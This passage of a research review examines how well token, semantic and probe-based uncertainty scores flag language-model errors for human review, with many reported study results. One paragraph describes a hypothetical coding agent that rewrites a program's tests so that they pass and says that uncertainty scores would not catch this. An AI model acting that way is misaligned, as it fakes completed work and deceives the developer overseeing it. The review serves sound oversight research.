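*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports a similar upper limit for scores that need no labels. On TruthfulQA, its best score, which combines estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, averaged 0.63 over four models.

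The probes' success suggests that a model's activations contain information about correctness that is missing from its output probabilities. Cho and colleagues found that this information affects what the model writes. When they pushed Qwen2 7B's activations towards the "correct" side during generation, its error rate fell from 56% to 52%, and pushing the other way raised it to 61%. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

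But the probes had advantages over semantic entropy. They learned from labelled examples and judged answers supplied by the dataset, while semantic entropy measures the spread of the model's own answers. Cho and colleagues leave using probes on freely generated text to future work. On three more ordinary question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2 7B, about as well as a classifier based on the activations.

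Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on those three sets. Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. A developer who wants to catch confident errors with probes therefore needs varied, labelled examples of them.

### Testing a consensus from outside

Another model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors. They therefore gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and averaged its score with the original probe's. For probes tested on a new dataset, this raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

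The second model needs only one pass and does not have to be large. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting gave the original probe no weight, so the score came from the larger model alone.

*Uncovering Confident Failures* measures how much the answers of several similarly sized models differ in meaning, and adds this to the usual measure of one model's self-consistency. All methods that compare models this way fail on errors that the models share. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. This is compatible with the 9.6% figure because that figure also counts questions that the second model got right.

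*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical system that has Qwen3 8B answer each multiple-choice question eight times and, if the answers differ, retrieves documents and repeats the process. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 59% of questions. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A system could also search for evidence against an answer.

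Their method, ProbeGuard, challenges each unanimous answer:

1. The model writes search queries designed to find support for the other options.
2. The system uses them to retrieve documents from a medical collection.
3. The model answers eight more times with the documents in view and an instruction to act as devil's advocate.
4. The system records how many of the new answers keep the original choice.

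The majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones, depending on the question set. The documents caused most of these changes. On MedQA, the devil's-advocate instruction alone changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents overturned 1% of the wrong ones. The model abandoned 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones when given the retrieved evidence and a neutral instruction.

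Those last two rates are less impressive as counts, about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones, and 88 wrong answers survived the challenge. The full test took a median of 114 seconds, compared with 72 for answering the question.

ProbeGuard therefore ranks answers by combining two measures: how many of the eight new answers keep the original choice, and whether the explanations behind the original answers support one another. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.685 on unanimous MedQA answers. With a threshold chosen on labelled questions, the system answered 55% of this group and would refer the rest to a clinician. Its error rate was 9.0% on the questions it answered, compared with 13.4% if it had answered the whole group.

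The average token log-probability of the model's responses also had an AUROC of 0.680 among unanimous MedQA answers, nearly the same as ProbeGuard's combined score, and using the two together raised the AUROC to 0.730. Across all MedQA questions, however, its AUROC was 0.40, worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and models with about 8 billion parameters, so results could differ for free-text answers.

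### Questions with several right answers

Uncertainty scores also flag correct answers. A model asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen* might say "Elsa" half the time and "Anna" the other half. Both answers are correct, but the semantic entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a model split evenly between Canberra and Sydney when asked for Australia's capital.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why no analysis of the model's answers alone can separate the two cases. Let p be the model's distribution over meanings and p* the true distribution of answers. Their measure of total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between them, which has two parts:

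cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation among the true answers. The second, treated as epistemic uncertainty, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the divergence is −log p(right answer), so a model that spreads its probability widely must have a large divergence.

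This link does not hold when there are several right answers. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the divergence is zero when the true distribution is also even and 1 bit when only one of the answers is right. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it is also the same.

Tomov and colleagues tested this on MAQA and AmbigQA, two sets of questions with multiple right answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords on Wikipedia. The figures below cover six models and give the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by their divergence, so 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing.

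| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The collapse is striking, but the divergence is an odd target for escalation. On Wikipedia, Elsa accounts for about two thirds of the mentions and Anna for a third. A model that always answers "Elsa" diverges infinitely from those frequencies, yet a reviewer would never find a mistake.

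*Why Don't You Know?* measures correctness instead. It tests 16 uncertainty measures on five models, using 539 questions written in three versions. One version has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one leaves out information needed to answer. The paper scores each measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when the measure ranks answers no better than chance and 1 when it ranks them perfectly.

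| Score | Single answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and underspecified questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |

Averaged over the models, all 16 measures did worse in both of the harder settings, though for two of the models, a few measures improved slightly on questions with several right answers. The two settings caused opposite problems. Questions with several right answers made uncertainty too high because the model's probability was split among the answers, as it was among the primes below 100 in Lin and colleagues' test.

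Uncertainty scores were too low on underspecified questions. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so the scores reflected little of the missing information. The researchers counted any such answer as wrong, even if it matched what the user meant. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline on measures that do not require token probabilities.

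Newer methods are designed to measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses an ambiguity signal to adjust the uncertainty score before deciding which answers to reject. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from the possible readings of a question without generating answers, because answers also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. The second method suits underspecified questions, where asking the user is more useful than sending the output to a reviewer. It would not by itself help with the English Civil War question, which has one clear reading and two right answers.

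### Actions that a model is sure of

An output can also be harmful without containing a factual error. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent has learned in training that rewriting the tests earns the same reward as fixing the program. The agent may give the first step of rewriting the tests a probability close to 1, and every plan sampled from it may be the same. Neither token entropy nor semantic entropy would be high, although the developer would reject the action. OATML's definition of confabulation excludes such cases. Monitoring for such misconduct usually examines an agent's actions and written reasoning, where a reviewer can see what the agent is doing regardless of its confidence.

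### Whether it is enough to catch some errors

Supporters of uncertainty scores can accept all this and reply that the scores were never meant to catch every failure. OATML describes semantic entropy as progress on "a portion of the problem" of overseeing models and says the method does not guarantee factuality. An arbitrary error can seem as plausible to a reader as a consistent one, so a method that finds only arbitrary errors still prevents some harm.

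Chen and colleagues consider a related objection, that uncertainty should measure what a model believes rather than what is true. On this view, a score that shows high confidence in a misconception is working correctly, and the fault is in the model. They accept the distinction in theory but argue that a safeguard is useful only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones. That is the right goal for escalation, but a score can contribute to it without achieving it alone.

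There is also a mathematical reason to expect confidence to be informative when questions have one right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove a bound on how often a model with a low average loss can be confidently wrong. If a model gives a wrong meaning a probability of 99%, the right one has a probability of at most 1%, and so a surprisal of at least 6.6 bits. A model whose average surprisal for the right meaning is 0.5 bits can therefore make such errors on at most about 7.5% of questions. On questions where the average is 6.6 bits or more, the bound does not rule out the model being confidently wrong every time.

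The medical results of Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. On MedQA, the error rate was 13.4% when the eight answers agreed immediately and 58.2% when agreement took four rounds. But on the expert-level questions, immediate agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues, who call agreement "graded evidence, not certification", found that it predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

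A trigger that catches only some errors changes which errors remain. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 inconsistent and 20 consistent, and a trigger catches 60 of the inconsistent errors and none of the consistent ones. If reviewers correct everything they receive, the number of errors falls from 100 to 40, but half of the remaining errors are consistent, up from a fifth. Users who take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety will be most misled by these consistent errors. A developer can't tell from the scores how many there are, and would have to estimate the number by checking a random sample of accepted outputs against outside evidence.

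## How much of the spread over next tokens is wording? Evidence from speakers and models

Uncertainty scores mostly miss errors that a model repeats consistently. For other errors, the first disputed point is how much of the spread over next tokens comes from wording. The entropy identity shows that wording adds to the total, but it doesn't give the amount. People are a useful comparison because a language model learns its probabilities from what they write. The variation in what people say or write in the same context is called production variability.

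### Names for a picture

The simplest case is a drawing of one object. In 1980, the psychologists Snodgrass and Vanderwart published 260 line drawings with data on how people respond to them. Forty American English speakers supplied the names, according to *Standardizing norms for 180 coloured Snodgrass and Vanderwart pictures in Kannada language*, a 2022 paper. Snodgrass and Vanderwart summarised the names for each drawing with a statistic called H, where p is the share of people who gave a particular name:

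H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

This is the formula for token entropy, with shares of people in place of a model's probabilities. If half the participants write "sofa" and half write "couch", H is 1 bit, even though nobody doubts what the drawing shows.

*Cultural Influences on Name Agreement*, a 2026 paper, summarises British research by Vitkovitch and Tyrrell on why people disagree on what to call an object. Some objects have several correct names, and some names have longer and shorter forms. Only 64% agreed on a name for a television, for example, because people wrote "television", "TV" and "TV set". Other disagreement is less harmless, because some participants name the wrong object.

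H can also rise because people no longer know an object. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, a 2026 update of the norms, found almost the same average H as in 1980 (0.55 against 0.56). But H for the ashtray, which everyone had given the same name in 1980, rose to 2.61 bits, about what six equally common names would give. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that fewer people are familiar with ashtrays.

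H is sometimes calculated without the people who don't know a name. In a set of French norms, only 21% of participants agreed on a name for an anteater, yet H was 1.78 bits. With every participant counted, H would have been at least 2.25 bits, so the calculation must have excluded some of them, presumably those who gave no name. *North-American Norms for Name Disagreement* (2012) explains that naming studies can let people write that they don't know the object or don't know its name. A next-token distribution has no separate category for ignorance, so unless a model has learned to write "I don't know", its ignorance may appear only as a spread over names.

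Variation depends heavily on the objects. *The Bank of Standardized Stimuli (BOSS)*, a 2010 set of 480 photographs, had an average H of 1.65 bits, about three times the figure for the 1980 drawings. For the 97 objects in both sets, the averages were much closer, at 0.82 and 0.50.

H measures disagreement between people, each of whom may always use the same word. Someone who says "couch" today will probably say it tomorrow. A model trained on text from both people who say "sofa" and people who say "couch" has to divide its probability between the two words, unless the context indicates which kind of writer to imitate. Its spread over wordings can therefore be wider than any one writer's.

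### Translations, simplifications, stories and replies

When people write longer texts, they vary in what they say as well as how they say it. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of variation in four tasks where several people had responded to the same input. They then drew ten outputs for each input from a model suited to the task.

They compared pairs of texts using three distances, each between 0 and 1. Lexical distance is the share of words, or short sequences of words, that the texts do not have in common. Syntactic distance applies the same calculation to parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Semantic distance compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of the texts' meanings.

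| Task | Human versions | Variation among people | Model | Variation among the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating English into German | 10 extra translations of 500 sentences | Low | OpusMT | Much lower than people's |
| Simplifying a sentence | 10 simplifications of 2,000 sentences | Low | Flan-T5 | Somewhat lower |
| Writing a story from a prompt | 5 or more stories for 759 prompts | Low in syntax, higher in words and meaning | GPT-2 | Moderately higher |
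| Replying in a conversation | 5 extra replies in 1,028 conversations | Highest on all three distances | DialoGPT | Moderately higher |

Translators have to preserve the meaning of the original, so most of the variation among their translations is in wording. When the researchers compared two groups of people, the groups' translations were closer in meaning than in form, while the reverse was true of their stories.

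In translation, where the wording objection should apply most strongly, the model's outputs varied much less than people's. Ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while all ten outputs from OpusMT used "vorsichtig reagiert". Such a model has little wording entropy, so a token score would cause fewer false alarms than the variety among human translators suggests. However, OpusMT may be unusual because its developers trained it with label smoothing, which changes how a model spreads its probability.

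The model's extra variation in conversation was partly a sign of failure. After one speaker said "I've got a business call that I really need to take", all five human replies were short and of the same appropriate kind, such as "Sure! Go ahead." DialoGPT's replies did not keep to one kind and were mostly long statements, including "You don't need a business call. You need a friend."

Missing information had a similar effect in one of the story tasks. A prompt asked for an entry in a history book about a fictional world and told writers to make their entries fit together. The human writers could read one another's contributions and wrote quite similar stories, while GPT-2's stories, generated without those contributions, differed much more. GPT-2's uncertainty was epistemic, since access to the other stories would have reduced it.

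In both examples, the useful signal was how much more the model varied than people did on the same input. A developer with several human answers to each input could measure this directly, but a system in use rarely has even one. The human figures also depend on how researchers collect the data. In the conversation task, two or three people wrote all the extra replies to each conversation and were told to avoid short, generic ones, which may have made the replies more varied than ordinary conversation. The models are several generations old, and their tendency to vary more or less than people may not carry over to current ones.

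### Guessing the next word

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compared people and models at a single word, which is closer to what a token score measures. They used the Provo Corpus, for which about 40 people read each of 2,687 openings of English passages and wrote a word that could come next. For every opening, the researchers compared the share p of people who gave each word with the model's probability q for it:

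distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Random halves of the same group of people had an average distance of 0.42, partly because each half had only about 20 members. The average distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM and 0.76 for ChatGPT, which had further training on human feedback.

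GPT-2's predictions matched people's answers least where those answers varied most. They matched much better where the context nearly determined the next word, for example after a verb that needs a particular preposition.

The models' spread differed from people's in meaning as well as in choice of word. Ilia and Aziz automatically grouped words with similar meanings and found a similar pattern to before, although the grouping was rough. If the gap came from a preference for different synonyms, most of it should have disappeared. A developer therefore can't find a model's doubt by subtracting the human amount of variability from token entropy, because that assumes the model reproduces human variability.

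GPT-2 nevertheless looked well calibrated on a standard test, which compares a model's confidence in its top word with how often that word matches the original text. The average gap between the two was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for the distribution of people's answers. Ilia and Aziz conclude that the test is unreliable when several words are acceptable, because it counts only one of them as correct.

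### Paraphrases and other continuations

Neither the story data nor the next-word data directly separates what a person wants to say from how they say it. Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) separate the two in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* by comparing what speakers said with two sets of alternatives.

Suppose a speaker has said "My boss confirmed" and is about to add "that we were absolutely crazy". Goal-directed alternatives are other endings that make the same point, such as "that we were wildly off the mark". Goal-agnostic alternatives are any endings that make sense in the context, such as "that the meeting has been rescheduled" or "that I have her full support". A speaker who has decided what to say chooses among the goal-directed alternatives, while a listener who doesn't know what is coming has to allow for all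 the goal-agnostic ones.

A language model given only "My boss confirmed" is in the listener's position. Its next-token distribution covers continuations with many different messages, so the entropy includes uncertainty about the message as well as how it is worded.

The researchers built both sets of alternatives from recorded English conversations:

1. They selected 1,342 statements and questions of 10 to 30 words from the Switchboard corpus and cut each one after its main verb.
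2. GPT-4o wrote ten paraphrases of each full sentence, keeping the words before the cut.
3. GPT-4o also completed each opening freely. It wrote ten continuations without any earlier conversation, ten with only the previous utterance and ten with the conversation so far.
4. GPT-4o judged which of these continuations were paraphrases of what the speaker had said. It was right in 98.75% of the 400 judgements that the researchers checked by hand.
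5. GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, supplied the surprisal of every continuation.

The analysis covers the 309 openings for which GPT-4o produced all ten paraphrases, with 12,360 generated continuations. The researchers then kept 6,335 continuations, chosen to match the human sentences in length and in how evenly surprisal was spread across their words.

The main test measured how often the speaker's own continuation had the lowest surprisal in its set. The table also shows how often it was the shortest.

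| | Among paraphrases | Among all plausible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's words had the lowest surprisal | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| Speaker's words were the shortest | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| Expected by chance | 16.5% | 7.2% |

Surprisal predicted the speaker's choice of words much better once the message was fixed. A second analysis compared the speaker's words with one alternative at a time, and surprisal's effect was about seven times as strong among paraphrases as among all plausible continuations.

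This result suggests that wording varies less in practice than the number of possible paraphrases would imply. A sentence with 1,024 possible wordings has 10 bits of wording entropy if people use them all equally often, but far less if people usually choose from a few of them.

The paraphrases may have inflated the effect. A model that has to write ten different versions of a sentence will probably include some awkward ones, which would make the speaker's words look more probable by comparison. The worked example in GPT-4o's prompt also included paraphrases that added details, such as a dog wagging its tail, and added details tend to raise total surprisal because each word adds to it. But length alone can't explain the result, because the speaker's words were the shortest in only 28.6% of the paraphrase sets.

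The free continuations give more direct evidence of how much of the spread is wording. Utting and colleagues describe the share that paraphrased the speaker's sentence as "small but non-zero", and it rose when GPT-4o had more of the conversation to work from. The sizes of the paraphrase sets are consistent with a small share. Before the researchers matched lengths, the chance of picking the speaker's words at random from a set averaged 9.3%. A set of ten paraphrases and the speaker's own words would give 9.1%, so the free continuations seem to have added few paraphrases.

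GPT-4o therefore rarely made the speaker's point unless the researchers asked it to. Much of the spread over continuations at this position comes from differences in message. This is evidence against the claim that the spread is mostly wording, but it does not make the spread a sign of error. A boss can confirm many things, and a model that could mention any of them is not necessarily wrong about the one it picks. Fadeeva and colleagues exclude this uncertainty about which claim to make from their score.

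How much of the spread comes from the message and how much from wording probably changes within a sentence. The researchers looked only at the point after the main verb, because a speaker is likely to have a plan by then but the sentence could still continue in many ways. A listener knows much more about the message after "My boss confirmed that the meeting has been" than right after "confirmed".

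Utting and colleagues did not measure whether a model's outputs were wrong, so applying their results to escalation is an inference. If the same pattern holds for a model's own answers, a token's uncertainty score will mostly reflect the range of possible messages early in a sentence and depend more on phrasing later. The score would indicate doubt about a fact only where the alternative tokens give conflicting versions of the same claim.

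### Semantic structure and average entropy

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) argue that how a text organises its meaning accounts for much of its token entropy. A language model divided each text into a few coherent parts, then kept dividing those parts until it reached single tokens or parts it classed as complete. This produced a "semantic tree", with the whole text at the top and tokens or short phrases at the bottom.

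To calculate an entropy for such trees, the researchers used a simple random model. It divides n tokens into K parts, some of which may be empty, and treats all the possible divisions as equally likely. The number of divisions is

Z = (n + K − 1)! / (n! (K − 1)!)

It then divides each part in the same way. With K = 2, two tokens can be divided in three ways (none and two, one and one, or two and none), so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. In long texts, the entropy per token approaches a value that depends only on K.

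In a random sample of 50 stories from a set of 925 from Reddit, the random model fitted the sizes of the parts best with K = 4, which predicts about 2.5 nats per token. The average surprisal of the full set under Llama 3.3 70B was 2.56 nats per token. The researchers chose K from the sizes of the parts, without using the surprisals, so the match is not circular. K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people and 6 for modern poetry. The average surprisals rose in the same order and were close to the predictions.

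The two figures match closely, but semantic structure can't account for nearly all of token entropy, because the wording can change while the tree stays the same. Changing every "Mary" in a story to "Anna", for example, leaves the tree unchanged. If a text determines its tree, the entropy identity applies, and taking both figures literally would leave only about 0.06 nats per token for everything else, including word choice. So either the real trees carry less information than the random model assigns to them, or the surprisal comes from a different mixture of causes.

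The sizes of the parts also provide little evidence about meaning. Sizes from random cuts of the stories fitted the model slightly better than sizes from the semantic divisions. The semantic divisions did recover more complete clauses, so they contained information about structure that the random cuts lacked. Zhong and colleagues say that their theory does not model word choice or fully break down the sources of entropy, and that readers should interpret the match mainly at the level of whole collections of text.

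Average token surprisal is higher for poetry than for children's stories, whether or not anything is wrong with the text. A threshold that a developer chose using one type of text may therefore send too many or too few outputs of another type to review.

### Entropy after fine-tuning

Post-training changes how a model's token entropy relates to meaning. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts in mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing.

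Fine-tuning greatly reduced the average entropy per token in most cases. The researchers express this average as a branching factor, the number of equally likely choices that would give the same entropy. Llama's branching factor fell from 5.3 to 1.5 on mathematics and from 8.2 to 3.1 on stories. Qwen's was already low on mathematics and fell only from 1.23 to 1.16.

The researchers then tested whether prompts with higher token entropy led to outputs with more varied meanings. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings and regressed it on token entropy, accounting for length, task, prompt and model family. The slope was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for fine-tuned ones.

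These slopes apply to the log-odds of the average distance, which lies between 0 and 1. For a set of outputs with an average distance of 0.20, an increase of one standard deviation in token entropy would raise the predicted distance to 0.33 for a base model and 0.65 for a fine-tuned one, with everything else unchanged.

Token entropy was clearly related to semantic diversity even in base models. The relationship would be weak if token entropy mostly reflected wording and wording varied independently of meaning. After fine-tuning, a given increase in token entropy went with a much larger increase in semantic diversity. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier work on code in which fine-tuning reduced variation in words while increasing variation in meaning.

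A steeper slope does not by itself show that token entropy predicts diversity more accurately. Fine-tuned models had a narrower range of entropies, so one standard deviation is a larger change relative to their usual range. Embeddings can also vary with wording, so part of the measured diversity may not be a difference in meaning.

More importantly for escalation, answers that differ in meaning do not always indicate doubt, because a question can have several right answers. Cheng and colleagues note that entropy does not directly capture factuality, and that they observed a change after fine-tuning without identifying its cause.

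### Forks in a line of reasoning

Models that reason step by step provide some of the best evidence that high entropy can mark important choices. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3 8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672.

The frequent words with the highest average entropy included "however", "wait", "thus", "suppose" and "since", which often introduce a new step, an assumption or a change of direction. Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest averages, and they mostly complete something the model has already begun. The researchers call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because different choices there can lead to different lines of reasoning.

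They tested this by setting separate temperatures for tokens with entropy above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering the temperature only at high-entropy tokens reduced the model's scores much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it at high-entropy tokens worked much better than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the output nonsensical.

A training experiment also suggests that these tokens matter. Researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but updated the model using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. A model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as with ordinary training, and one with 32 billion did 11 percentage points better on a set of 2025 competition problems. Training on only the other four fifths made performance much worse. These results would be hard to explain if the choices at high-entropy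 tokens affected only wording.

That does not show that most high-entropy tokens are forks. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens by their role in the reasoning instead of by entropy. More than half of them were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected different phrasings or calculations that left the overall approach unchanged.

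These findings are compatible. The words with the highest average entropy can be ones that direct the reasoning, even if most individual high-entropy tokens do not. The 10% figure also does not imply that the other 90% are wording. For example, a choice between two numbers in a calculation isn't planning, but it can decide whether the answer is right.

Even a word such as "however" can be a choice between synonyms. If the main alternative is "but", both may lead to the same next step. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", a choice that can produce high entropy without affecting the reasoning. When a choice does change the reasoning, both options may still lead to valid proofs, so high entropy there would not mean the model is about to make a mistake.

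Averaging token entropy over a whole chain of reasoning combines these choices into a score that is hard to interpret. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) finds that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total. The average depends mainly on a small number of high-entropy tokens, most of them transition words, so the paper treats it as a rough measure of how often such words occur. Hoche and colleagues point out that mean token entropy weights every position equally, even those with little bearing on the answer. A rule that escalates on this average could therefore flag a model for considering several approaches, even if it is certain of its conclusion.

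*Reasoning Pattern Matters* proposes a way to tell real forks in the reasoning from changes of wording. The system uses entropy to find candidate positions, replaces the token at each one with an alternative, and lets the model continue from there. If the replacement changes the course of the reasoning, the position is a fork. If not, the entropy there came from a choice that made no difference. This test measures the effect of a choice directly, but it has to generate new text for every position it checks, so it loses the advantage that makes token scores attractive for escalation, which is that they take little compute.

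## Can software tell whether two answers mean the same?

The second disputed point is about scores that compare meanings instead of tokens. These scores work only if software can recognise when two wordings give the same answer. If it wrongly splits "Canberra" and "Canberra, founded in 1913" into two meanings, a correct answer may go to review. Wrongly merging different answers is more dangerous, because if the software treats "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the same, the semantic entropy falls to zero and a guess skips review.

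### Equivalence and transitivity

Sorting answers into groups that don't overlap requires an equivalence relation, which has three properties:

- Reflexivity: every answer means the same as itself.
- Symmetry: if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A.
- Transitivity: if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes clustering methods as treating sameness this way. If entailment were judged perfectly, two-way entailment would have all three properties, because two answers that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances. But software estimates entailment one pair at a time, so its judgments about different pairs may be inconsistent.

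Suppose three samples from a model give the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge as "1932", "March 1932" and "19 March 1932". Strict two-way entailment treats these as three meanings because a less specific date does not entail a more specific one, so the semantic entropy is 1.58 bits even though all three answers are correct. If the software instead ignores one added detail but not two, it matches "1932" with "March 1932", and "March 1932" with "19 March 1932", but not "1932" with "19 March 1932", so its matching is not transitive.

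The result then depends on the order of the answers, because the standard procedure compares each new answer with the first member of each cluster. If "March 1932" comes first, both other answers join its cluster and the entropy is zero. Otherwise, there are two clusters and the entropy is 0.92 bits. A rule that escalates above 0.5 bits would therefore escalate these three answers only if the system didn't sample "March 1932" first.

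Developers have several ways around this. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) starts with the most probable answer, so sampling order doesn't matter, and compares later answers only with the most probable member of each group. This assumes transitivity, as the paper acknowledges. *VISTA* (2026) compares every pair of answers and clusters any that are connected by a chain of matches. Order no longer matters, but one vague answer can join two contradictory ones. If the software matches "France" with both "Paris" and "Lyon", all three end up together. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which groups claims from longer texts, also lets a claim join a cluster by matching any one member, but then runs a second algorithm to break up large clusters.

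### The same answer to which question?

Whether "Paris" and "a city in France" count as one answer depends on the question. If a user asks whether a museum is in France or Spain, both answers place it in France, but if the user asks which city it is in, only "Paris" answers the question. OATML makes a similar point about its BSkyB example, where the method treated a full date and a year as different answers, a distinction that would matter in some contexts but probably not in that one.

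*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) allows users to define equivalence to suit their needs. Under one definition it considers, two answers are equivalent if a language model gives them the same score. For escalation, a sensible definition would treat two answers as different only if a reviewer might accept one and correct the other. A developer would have to write this definition into the instructions for each task, because a general-purpose entailment model has no information about which differences matter to the reviewer.

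### Comparing answers and combining the comparisons

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, by Hoche and colleagues, argues that this judgement of sameness is the main weakness of meaning-based scores. The paper divides each score into two parts. An operator s compares two answers to a question, and its results for all pairs fill a matrix S. An aggregator F then turns the matrix into one number:

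uncertainty = F(S), where Sᵢⱼ = s(answer i, answer j, given the question)

Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy both use an entailment model to compare answers, but they combine its outputs differently. Hoche and colleagues say that researchers have mostly designed new ways to combine comparisons, while borrowing comparison methods built for other purposes.

They tested three borrowed operators on answers to Google search questions. The first uses a sentence encoder to turn each text into a vector, and counts two texts as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The second compares vectors from the language model's own internal states. The third uses an entailment model and averages the probabilities that each text entails the other. The last column gives results for an encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained as a replacement.

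| Operator | Pairs of answers | Correct verdict | Average similarity | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Different | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Internal states | A right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | Different | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Entailment model | The shortest and longest correct answers | Same | 0.29 | 0.80 |
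| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Same | 0.27 | 0.57 |

In the first test, the sentence "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859" and the same sentence with "Alfred Wallace" share nearly all their words, and the sentence encoder gave such contradictory pairs a high similarity. This is a problem because it gave an average of only 0.36 to the pairs in the last row, which are equivalent and consist of a correct sentence and its key fact.

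The entailment model's low scores have a different cause. "Charles Darwin" does not entail that Darwin published the book in 1859, so the model can be right about entailment and still be wrong about whether two answers name the same author.

These tests use pairs chosen to be difficult, so the averages do not show how often each operator fails on ordinary samples. The tests also favour the trained encoder, because its training data came from the same collection of questions and language model as the test pairs.

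### Training a replacement

To train the encoder, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of a right answer (the anchor), another right answer and a wrong answer, all to the same question. The encoder reads the question with each answer, and training minimises

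loss = max(0, s(anchor, wrong) − s(anchor, right) + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the second right answer is at least 0.2 more similar to the anchor than the wrong answer is. All three answers concern the same topic, so the encoder has to respond to the factual difference between the right answers and the wrong one. When the researchers took wrong answers from other questions instead, the mean AUROC of one of the resulting uncertainty scores fell from 0.759 to 0.705.

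The method doesn't need labels for which answers mean the same, but it assumes that all correct answers to a question do. This assumption fails for a request to name a prime below 100, where training would make the encoder represent "7" and "11" as similar. The training data also never pairs two wrong answers as equivalent. The paper gives one example to show that the encoder can still group them, in which two ways of saying that the capital of France is Madrid have a similarity of 0.98. If this holds generally, better comparison will lower the uncertainty score of consistent errors, because different wordings of the same error will more reliably fall into one cluster.

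The main experiment put the trained encoder into existing scores without changing their aggregators. It covered three language models and three models that also read images, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered three sets of questions, making 18 combinations, with 20 sampled answers per question. The table gives the mean AUROC.

| Score | Original version | With the trained encoder |
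|---|---|---|
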